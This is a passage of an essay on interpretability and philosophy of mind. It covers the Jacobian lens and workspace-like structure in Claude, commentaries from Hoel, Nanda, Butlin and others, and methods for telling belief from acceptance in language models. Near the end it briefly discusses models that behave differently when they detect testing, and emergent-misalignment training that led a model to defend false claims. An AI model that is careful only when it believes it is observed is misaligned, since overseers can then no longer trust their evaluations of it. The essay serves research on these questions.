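The experiments on reasoning resemble the earlier one in which Claude used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" as an intermediate step. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". In 50 problems with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new step 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

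Here too, the researchers tested representations they had built without the lens. For each unstated step, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the steps. Swapping the J-space part of these representations changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 problems, about the same as swapping lens vectors. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent, or 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space values fixed. Most of the effect on the answer therefore depended on the J-space part, even though it was a small part of the activation.

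### One edit, many tasks

A workspace is useful because different processes can all read its contents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes four prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Making the same replacement of "France" with "China" in the workspace each time led Claude to answer "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If Claude kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

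The swap worked less well across countries, months, animals and numbers, producing the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (about 40 percent). Doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures came when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. For small numbers, this could mean that Claude handles them outside the workspace or that the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

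The most striking experiments concern selectivity. The researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" and "French" in the model's activations while it read a question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

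This makes it hard to say what the model believes about the passage after the swap. On a dispositional view, it has some dispositions of a person who believes the passage is in French and some of a person who believes it is in Spanish. A representationalist might say that it has two representations of the language, which now conflict. Behavior alone could reveal the conflict, but not that the model uses one of the representations to answer questions and doesn't rely on it to write Spanish.

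A similar experiment used lines of text of a fixed width. Claude can break lines in the right place, so it must keep track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did when someone asked how long the lines were. When asked for the number's first letter, Claude answered "F", for a number in the forties. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "S" but didn't affect where Claude broke its lines.

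The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they used the widest range, accuracy on problems with an unstated step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. On math word problems, its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could refer back to the intermediate results it had written.

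The large losses in translation, summaries and trivia are harder to explain. Recalling a piece of trivia doesn't obviously take more deliberate thought than answering a multiple-choice question. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "able to proceed without the J-space", but then automatic tasks would, by definition, not need it. The Spanish passages are better evidence, because the theory gives a reason to expect in advance that continuing a text would be routine and that naming an author would not.

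### Dehaene and Naccache on the likeness to the brain

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They see the same division between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing that they have studied in people, along with limited capacity, wide connections and flexible use. They are also impressed that training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it.

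In their first draft, they objected that the researchers had not shown "ignition". When a faint image reaches human awareness, brain activity jumps suddenly to a strong, widespread state rather than growing in proportion to the image's strength. An image right at the threshold causes this jump only some of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues report a test of something similar. They replaced the input for a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

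(1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

where e_A and e_B are the numbers that stand for each name and α runs from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from B to A as α increased. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The researchers measured this without the lens. Dehaene and Naccache accept that it points toward ignition, though they still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

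About 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, whereas estimates of human working memory capacity are usually three or four items. But several vectors may belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the lens at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Other differences may matter more. The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep a thought active, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache think the model's depth and its rereading of its own text might partly make up for the lack of loops. They also doubt that Claude has a continuous sense of self, because it has no body and its weights do not change as a result of a conversation.

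The researchers adapted a test from psychology. Claude read a passage that implied a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the implied country's vector from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude was supposed to name a different country, the same removal made it fail about five times as often. This suggests that Claude needs the early representation to hold back an obvious answer.

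### A set, a stream or a workspace?

In the same collection, the philosophers and researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, meaning that it connects specialized modules and sends the same information to all of them.

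Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a privileged set of representations is strong. But these representations need not form a stream. Claude might make some available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through largely unrelated mechanisms.

There is some evidence of shared mechanisms. The researchers switched off the 1 percent of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying lens vectors from one token to another. The model then reported an inserted concept 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent, while its most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space. Nobody yet knows what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

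They also point out that lens vectors may be widely influential because the lens is built to find influential vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this by showing that the lens favors directions with large effects that stay consistent across contexts. It also proves that these directions can account for any share of the variation in a model's activations. The method could therefore partly explain the J-space's broad influence, but not its small size, which is a fact about Claude.

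The full workspace has the least support. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of separate modules, and without modules it is unclear what it would mean to send information to all of them. Van Duijn and colleagues list a global workspace in language models as "debated", and say an agent whose planning and action components share a memory comes closer to having one.

The lens probably gives a distorted picture. It has a vector for every token, so "dog" and "DOG" may each get one, while a concept that takes several tokens, such as "prompt injection", gets none. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts fit together, so the lens provides much less than the thought log Chalmers wants.

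Butlin and colleagues count the results as evidence of access consciousness and think they should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that language models have experiences. They remain very uncertain about experience because a workspace might produce it only alongside other things that all humans share, such as living cells or a body to look after. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any question about experience remains once access has been explained in enough detail. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

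In one experiment, researchers removed Claude's strongest lens vectors. Its descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of what another person felt on opening a letter. This suggests that the J-space supports writing about experience in general. The change in Claude's self-descriptions is therefore little evidence that it had been reporting feelings of its own.

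### Nanda's replication

In his commentary, Neel Nanda describes testing whether the main findings hold outside Anthropic. He and two junior colleagues applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. He considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He offers no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

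The replication had mixed results. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and asking it to think about something worked moderately well. Tests involving several languages succeeded, but tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because the experimenters made mistakes.

Results on two-step questions were ambiguous. If a model represents "Paris" roughly as "France" plus "capital city", swapping "France" for "China" might turn "Paris" into "Beijing" without the model having worked out the country first. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the explanation remains possible there. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

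*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower at all 11 layers tested than an older method did, the logit lens, which applies a model's last step directly to an earlier layer. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens was also worse at predicting Claude's next token. They wanted it to reveal intermediate steps, which a good predictor of the output may skip.

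### Hoel's circularity objection

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel thinks the project has a deeper flaw. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare what the theory predicts a system is conscious of with what they infer from other evidence, usually the system's reports. If the theory equates consciousness with availability for report, the prediction and the inference come from the same source and can never disagree, so no experiment could show that the theory is false. Hoel calls this problem strict dependency. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's work has this problem because the Jacobian lens measures how much an internal state affects the output, which he describes as "smeared reportability".

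One could reply that the researchers selected representations only for being reportable, and then found that they had the other four properties. Hoel anticipates this reply and asks how representations could be reportable without also supporting reasoning and generalization.

It could easily fail. When Claude explained that it had carried the 1, it reported a step that had played no part in its addition. A model might similarly form a representation of "spider" that it could use in speech, but get from webs to eight legs without using that representation. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then make the model more likely to say "ant" but leave its answer at "8". The definition of the lens doesn't rule this out, nor does it guarantee that a swap that changes Claude's answer about a Spanish author will leave its Spanish prose unchanged.

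*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an effect in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, that did not depend on the J-space. Swapping everything outside the J-space reduced the model's acceptance rate from about 47 percent to zero, the same as swapping the whole activation. Swapping the J-space part left the rate at 45 to 47 percent. So the method does not force the J-space to carry the effect. Claude's result on two-step problems could have come out differently, and an internal finding needs this independence to add to what behavior already shows.

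The reply is weaker for some of the other evidence. The lens selects partly for wide influence on later layers. The researchers also admit that their boundary between the workspace and the final layers was "somewhat post-hoc". This matters to Hoel because the J-space simply matches the output in the final layers. He adds that the logit lens, a more direct measure of what a model is about to say, captures much of the same structure. But this helps his case only if that structure is only readiness to speak, and the swaps suggest that it isn't.

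Hoel's objection would be right if someone used the experiments to confirm that consciousness is only conscious access, since no result about report, reasoning and flexible use could test that. But several of the experiments could have refuted the separate claim that Claude reasons with representations it can also report.

Some philosophers would resist Hoel's argument even about consciousness. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* replies to an earlier paper of his and points out that his reasoning assumes certain views are false. One is type-A materialism, which holds that once we have explained what consciousness does, nothing about it is left to explain. On that view, a theory isn't flawed for implying that consciousness and access can't occur without each other.

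### Do other models have the same structure?

Hoel's second objection, in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), applies to theories that avoid the first. He argues that if a theory's conclusion about whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on the system's reports, we can look for a substitute system that gives the same reports but leads to a different conclusion. We would then have no good reason to trust one system's reports over the other's.

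Hoel thinks open language models may be such substitutes for Claude. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of lens vectors at different layers of Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three distinct blocks, with the workspace in the middle. An outside programmer ran a similar analysis on a range of open models and found no such pattern. Some of these models converse much as Claude does and can solve problems in several steps. Hoel warns against relying too heavily on this analysis, since it is not an exact replication.

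Other work suggests that the pattern varies. Nanda's team saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. It found four workspace bands in one such model, Ouro, and a single flat plateau in another, Huginn. It also warns that the way researchers set up the lens can produce apparent changes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some layers made them look sharper than they are.

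However, a model could have all five properties without the three blocks. A stronger challenge would be an open model that solved the same two-step problems as Claude but kept the intermediate steps in a form that it could neither report nor use for other tasks. Such a pair would be a much bigger problem for a theory of consciousness that relies on reports than for a claim about reasoning, because researchers could test directly how each model uses its intermediate steps, without relying on its reports. They might then conclude that both models reason but only Claude has a workspace, unless they thought that reasoning requires being able to report one's steps.

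## Could behavior still have the last word?

Even the experiments on Claude's workspace depended on behavior, because the researchers judged each swap by what the model wrote next. Friedman and Duede think behavior should play a much larger part. They argue that an internal state with all the listed features of a belief or an intention might still be some other mental state that shares them. In their view, researchers can't rule this out unless they also observe the model in many contexts.

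### Belief and acceptance

Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not you think it is true. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) gives the example of scientists who accept Newtonian mechanics as a useful approximation, although they know quantum mechanics has replaced it. People can decide to accept something for practical reasons, but they can't simply decide to believe it.

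Suppose a chatbot plans a route on the assumption that a bridge is closed. It might believe the bridge is closed, or it might think the bridge is probably open but assume the worst because the route is for an ambulance. Either way, the assumption guides its plans and has to fit with its other premises, so an internal state that represents the bridge as closed could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

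Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. If the council announces that the bridge has reopened, a belief that it is closed should disappear. If the passenger turns out to be a tourist in no hurry, that belief should remain, but an acceptance that the bridge is closed should disappear. Friedman and Duede doubt that a truth probe could detect this difference, and they think that designing training data for a probe that did would be a research project in itself.

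The test is harder than it sounds, because what a believer does also depends on the stakes. Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the bridge is closed. A detour costs 5 minutes, and reaching a closed bridge costs a tourist 15. If p is the probability that the bridge is closed, the chatbot should choose the detour only if

15p > 5, which means p > 1/3,

so it sends the tourist across. For an ambulance, reaching a closed bridge might be as bad as losing 60 minutes. The threshold is then 5/60, or about 8 percent, and the ambulance should take the detour. The chatbot's belief is the same in both cases.

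Researchers therefore have to find out whether the estimate changed or only the route. They could offer the chatbot a free look at a traffic camera. If it is acting on an estimate of 20 percent, it has a good reason to look. If it has accepted that the bridge is closed, it may not bother. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition under which an agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it were certain the claim is true.

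Some philosophers also think that a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. If so, even a changed estimate would not rule out belief. But this problem affects behavioral tests as well as probes, and researchers can run a probe in the same range of contexts as a behavioral test.

Friedman and Duede make a similar complaint about the search for intentions. Williams doubts that Claude commits to a rhyme, because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" influence the line it writes. Friedman and Duede reply that people keep backup plans too, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. For example, someone whose favorite restaurant may be full might park near several others. This reply shows that Claude could be committed to one rhyme while a second influences the line, but not that it is. A backup should take over only when something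 blocks the first plan. If Claude often chooses "habit" on repeated runs when nothing blocks "rabbit", then "habit" is more like a competing option than a backup.

### The electric fish

Friedman and Duede model their proposal on a debate in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that researchers with powerful tools for recording and controlling neurons were neglecting the behavior those neurons produce. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by generating an electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two fish whose fields have the same frequency meet, they change their frequencies to avoid jamming each other. Walter Heiligenberg traced the circuit for this response from sensory input to motor output.

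In experiments of this kind, researchers typically distorted the field across the whole fish. But a fish treats a distortion that broad as communication from another fish, while prey distort only a small part of the field. Researchers did not fully understand this until they tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and calculated the signals that would reach the brain. When they then applied small, local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes those signals differently. Something similar may have happened since. *Encoding and Perception of Electro-communication Signals in Apteronotus leptorhynchus* reports that fish respond strongly to some signals that recording studies had not considered, mainly because those signals occur in the wild.

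Researchers missed the filter because of the inputs they chose, even though they understood a nearby circuit extremely well. Truth probes might have the same weakness, since researchers usually train them on short, isolated sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Researchers learned which signals to use by watching fish hunt, but they found the filter only when they recorded from the brain.

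Krakauer and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from neural activity. Mirror neurons in monkeys fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no independent behavioral experiment had shown any understanding for the neurons to explain. The same objection would apply to a "belief feature" in a model that nobody had tested for belief in any other way.

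Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying the model's training, its standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models read or argued about an issue, such as a ban on single-use plastics, and afterward changed both their stated opinions and their choices. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without assuming that the models have beliefs. That makes their program useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it leaves open whether the model thinks.

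### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that language models reason, mainly because of how they behave. They ask Claude how many ways a race between four people can end with exactly one tie, between two of them. The answer is 36, because there are 6 ways to choose the tied pair and 6 ways to order the three resulting places, and Claude gets it right. They hold that a right answer to a complex question is normally a sign of reasoning, unless there is evidence of something else, such as memorization. They argue that finding the steps inside the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that it reasoned.

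To show that a rule can guide someone's behavior without appearing in the processes that produce it, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module", which encodes the rules of grammar. She doesn't use the module to talk, but puts sentences together from remembered phrases and quick tricks. The module occasionally checks the results and corrects the tricks. They say that she is following the rules of grammar, even though someone who examined her brain while she spoke would find only the tricks. The checking could even happen outside her head, if a linguist or her whole community corrected her. Similarly, a model might be reasoning by a logical rule even if nothing in its activations looks like that rule.

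This is plausible for grammar, where following a rule may largely mean being held to a shared standard, but less plausible for working something out. If a teacher uses a calculator to correct a child's memorized sums, the answers become correct, but the child still hasn't worked any of them out. The example also counts more against examining a system at a single moment than against examining its insides. Researchers who followed the small addition network through training could see a general method replace memorized answers.

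Internal findings aren't sufficient, the argument goes, because they don't by themselves establish what a network's internal states represent. Researchers might look for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, notice that it resembles a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels that people interpreted as a snout. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

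Cappelen and Dever are right that a label needs more support than a resemblance, but interventions can provide some. When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which a mere resemblance would give no reason to expect. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings of this kind, combined with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought. Their claim is therefore weaker than it may sound, because a finding can be good evidence of thought without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as a smoke alarm is good evidence of a fire.

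### Inferring minds from behavior

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend a "behavioral inference principle", on which we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps explain and predict its behavior. They reject the requirement to show first that a machine carries out the same computations as a conscious brain. Scientists arrived at their theories of those computations by trying to explain behavior, so Palminteri and Wu think it would be odd to demand more than behavioral evidence from a machine.

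They express the inference with Bayes' theorem,

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B),

where C is consciousness and B is the behavior. They say that C could be any other hidden property, so the principle could also apply to reasoning or belief. The formula leaves room for the gaming problem, since training on human text raises P(B), the chance of seeing the behavior whether or not the system is conscious. P(C) is low for language models because they are physically so unlike us. Palminteri and Wu conclude that current models are very likely not conscious.

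They dismiss Block's lookup machine because it could not be built and would take far too long to reply. They think a scientist who receives prompt, sensible answers to almost any question would be justified in inferring intelligence. That is good advice about evidence, but it doesn't answer Block's claim about what intelligence is. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the more radical position that Block attacked. He argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

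Palminteri and Wu don't go so far. Some conscious patients are so paralyzed that they can't even move their eyes. Brain recordings that resemble those of other conscious people can be enough to show that these patients are conscious. Palminteri and Wu add that scientists first identified these brain patterns by their correlation with behavior. So on their account, the inference has to start from behavior, but other evidence can sometimes correct it.

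### Predicting choices from one inferred belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) provides the most precise behavioral evidence about belief. Nine models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether players in the party game Werewolf were secretly werewolves, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result. The researchers used 500 cases of each kind and, for each case, requested three probability judgments and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen a patient.

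Most of the decisions came with stated payoffs. In one version, the model could take a bet that gained r points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that puts the probability of disease at p should accept if

rp − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1 / (r + 1).

When r is 2, the threshold is 33.3 percent, and when r is 19, it is 5 percent. Other versions gave the threshold directly, or gave how many times worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. All of these versions present the same decision to someone who only wants the best average result.

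For each case, the researchers then used some of the responses to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. They had to limit how the number could relate to the responses. For example, a higher degree of belief always had to make a "yes" more likely. Without such limits, a flexible enough rule could encode any behavior in one number, much as a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

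For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions had an R² between 60 and 90 percent. Inferring two numbers instead of one did not improve them. The best models were also good at reporting the number, since a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

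These results count somewhat against the hypothesis that the models merely accept things. One estimate still predicted most of the choices when the payoffs changed and the evidence stayed the same. But the payoffs were only points mentioned in a prompt, so it isn't clear that anything was at stake for the models.

Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other words. The researchers also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general, a possibility the researchers raise but do not settle. They also leave open whether a belief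 requires a particular kind of internal state, and acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything.

### When more behavior doesn't help

Observing a system in more contexts helps only if rival explanations predict different behavior in some of them. If two networks add three numbers in different orders, we could never tell them apart by their answers, but we could by swapping their intermediate totals.

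Krakauer and colleagues describe a similar case in animals. Barn owls and gerbils both locate a sound in the dark by comparing when it reaches each ear. In owls, signals from the two ears travel along delay lines to neurons that respond when both signals arrive together, so the sound's direction determines which neurons fire. Gerbils use a different algorithm and circuit. Studying the task gave researchers a hypothesis, but they needed anatomy and recordings to find out which animals it was true of.

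Such differences matter to anyone asking whether a system reached its answer by certain steps, though they might not matter to someone deciding only whether to trust it. Some also matter in practice. Friedman and Duede mention that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If a model is careful only during tests and recognizes every test, more tests won't expose it. Researchers might still find the state that marks a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model becomes less careful.

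The weaker models' reluctance to bet is a less extreme case. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60 percent but refuses a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. On average, the bet would gain

2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 points.

If a model states a probability in one prompt but declines a bet which that probability favors in a second, mentioning the bet may have lowered its estimate, or the estimate may have stayed the same and the model avoids bets. Asking for the probability again may not help, because that question could bring back the original estimate. If researchers knew which activations carried the estimate, they could copy them from the first prompt into the second. If the model then accepted the bet, this would suggest that mentioning the bet had lowered its estimate.

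Researchers still judge these interventions by what the system does, and a defender of behavioral evidence can cite this in its favor. But the behavior is informative only because the researchers know what they changed inside the system.

### A combined procedure

The two approaches complement each other if researchers define the capacity by behavior, use internal evidence to propose a mechanism for it, and then use the mechanism to predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. New predictions can provide such tests because a mistaken account of the mechanism is unlikely to get surprising predictions right.

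Researchers have already done part of this for belief and acceptance. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They tested claims a character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They measured how strongly the model defended each claim when challenged and whether it reasoned from the claim in later answers. They also used a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

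The table compares Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The first used 300 sample answers in character. The second, called character training, also taught the model to describe itself as the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful more generally.

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Rise in probe score |
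|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

After the first kind of training, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but it usually dropped the character's false claims when challenged, and the probe score hardly changed. This looks more like accepting claims to play a role than believing them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that models gave up claims introduced through a prompt more easily under repeated challenge than claims they had been trained on. After the other two kinds of training, the model held on to its claims about equally firmly when challenged, but the probe score rose more than twice as much in the misaligned model. The comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different claims,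 including denials of historical atrocities.

Sticking to a claim when challenged is also an imperfect test of belief. The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", which might make a reasonable believer waver, while a model committed to pretending would keep asserting the claim. Learning a claim from many documents also doesn't show that a model weighs evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a Llama model rated many of its training documents as highly likely to be machine-written but still adopted the claims in them.

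A fuller test could return to the bridge. Researchers would write many route-planning problems that vary the evidence and the stakes independently. They would then look for two internal states. One, the estimate, should change when the council announces that the bridge has reopened, but not when an ambulance replaces a tourist. The other, the premise, should indicate whether the current plan treats the bridge as closed. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 20 percent and a tourist as the passenger. If researchers have identified the two states correctly, changing each one should have different effects:

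| Change inside the model | Route for the tourist | Stated chance that the bridge is closed | Advice to someone else about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the estimate to 95% | Detour | About 95% | Avoid it |
| Switch on the premise for this plan | Detour | Still about 20% | Use it |

If both changes produced these effects in problems that researchers hadn't used to find the two states, we would have good evidence that the model distinguishes what it believes from what it merely assumes. If they found only one state, which shifted with the stakes and controlled all three responses, the case for a stable belief would be much weaker. The model might instead have different beliefs in different contexts, and researchers would need to revise their description of the behavior before searching again.

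They would also have to ensure that the model treated the stakes as real. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A model that reads about an ambulance might act like a dispatcher in a television drama, regardless of what it would do with a real ambulance.

Knowing the mechanism could also help researchers choose ordinary conversations to try. Suppose they found that the word "patient" switches on the premise, whether or not anyone is in a hurry. They could then predict that the model will send a patient going home from a routine checkup on a needless detour. They could check this with just a prompt, but they might never have thought to write it without looking inside the model.
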